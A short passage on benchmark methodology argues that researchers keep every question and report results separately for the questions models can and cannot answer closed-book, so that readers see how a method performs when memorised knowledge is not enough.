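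Removing every question that any of the compared models can answer closed-book would treat the models more evenly, but the test would shrink with each model added, and the remaining questions would be increasingly obscure or faulty. Researchers can instead keep every question and report results separately for those the models could and couldn't answer closed-book. Readers can then see how a method performs when memory isn't enough, as well as its score on the full benchmark.
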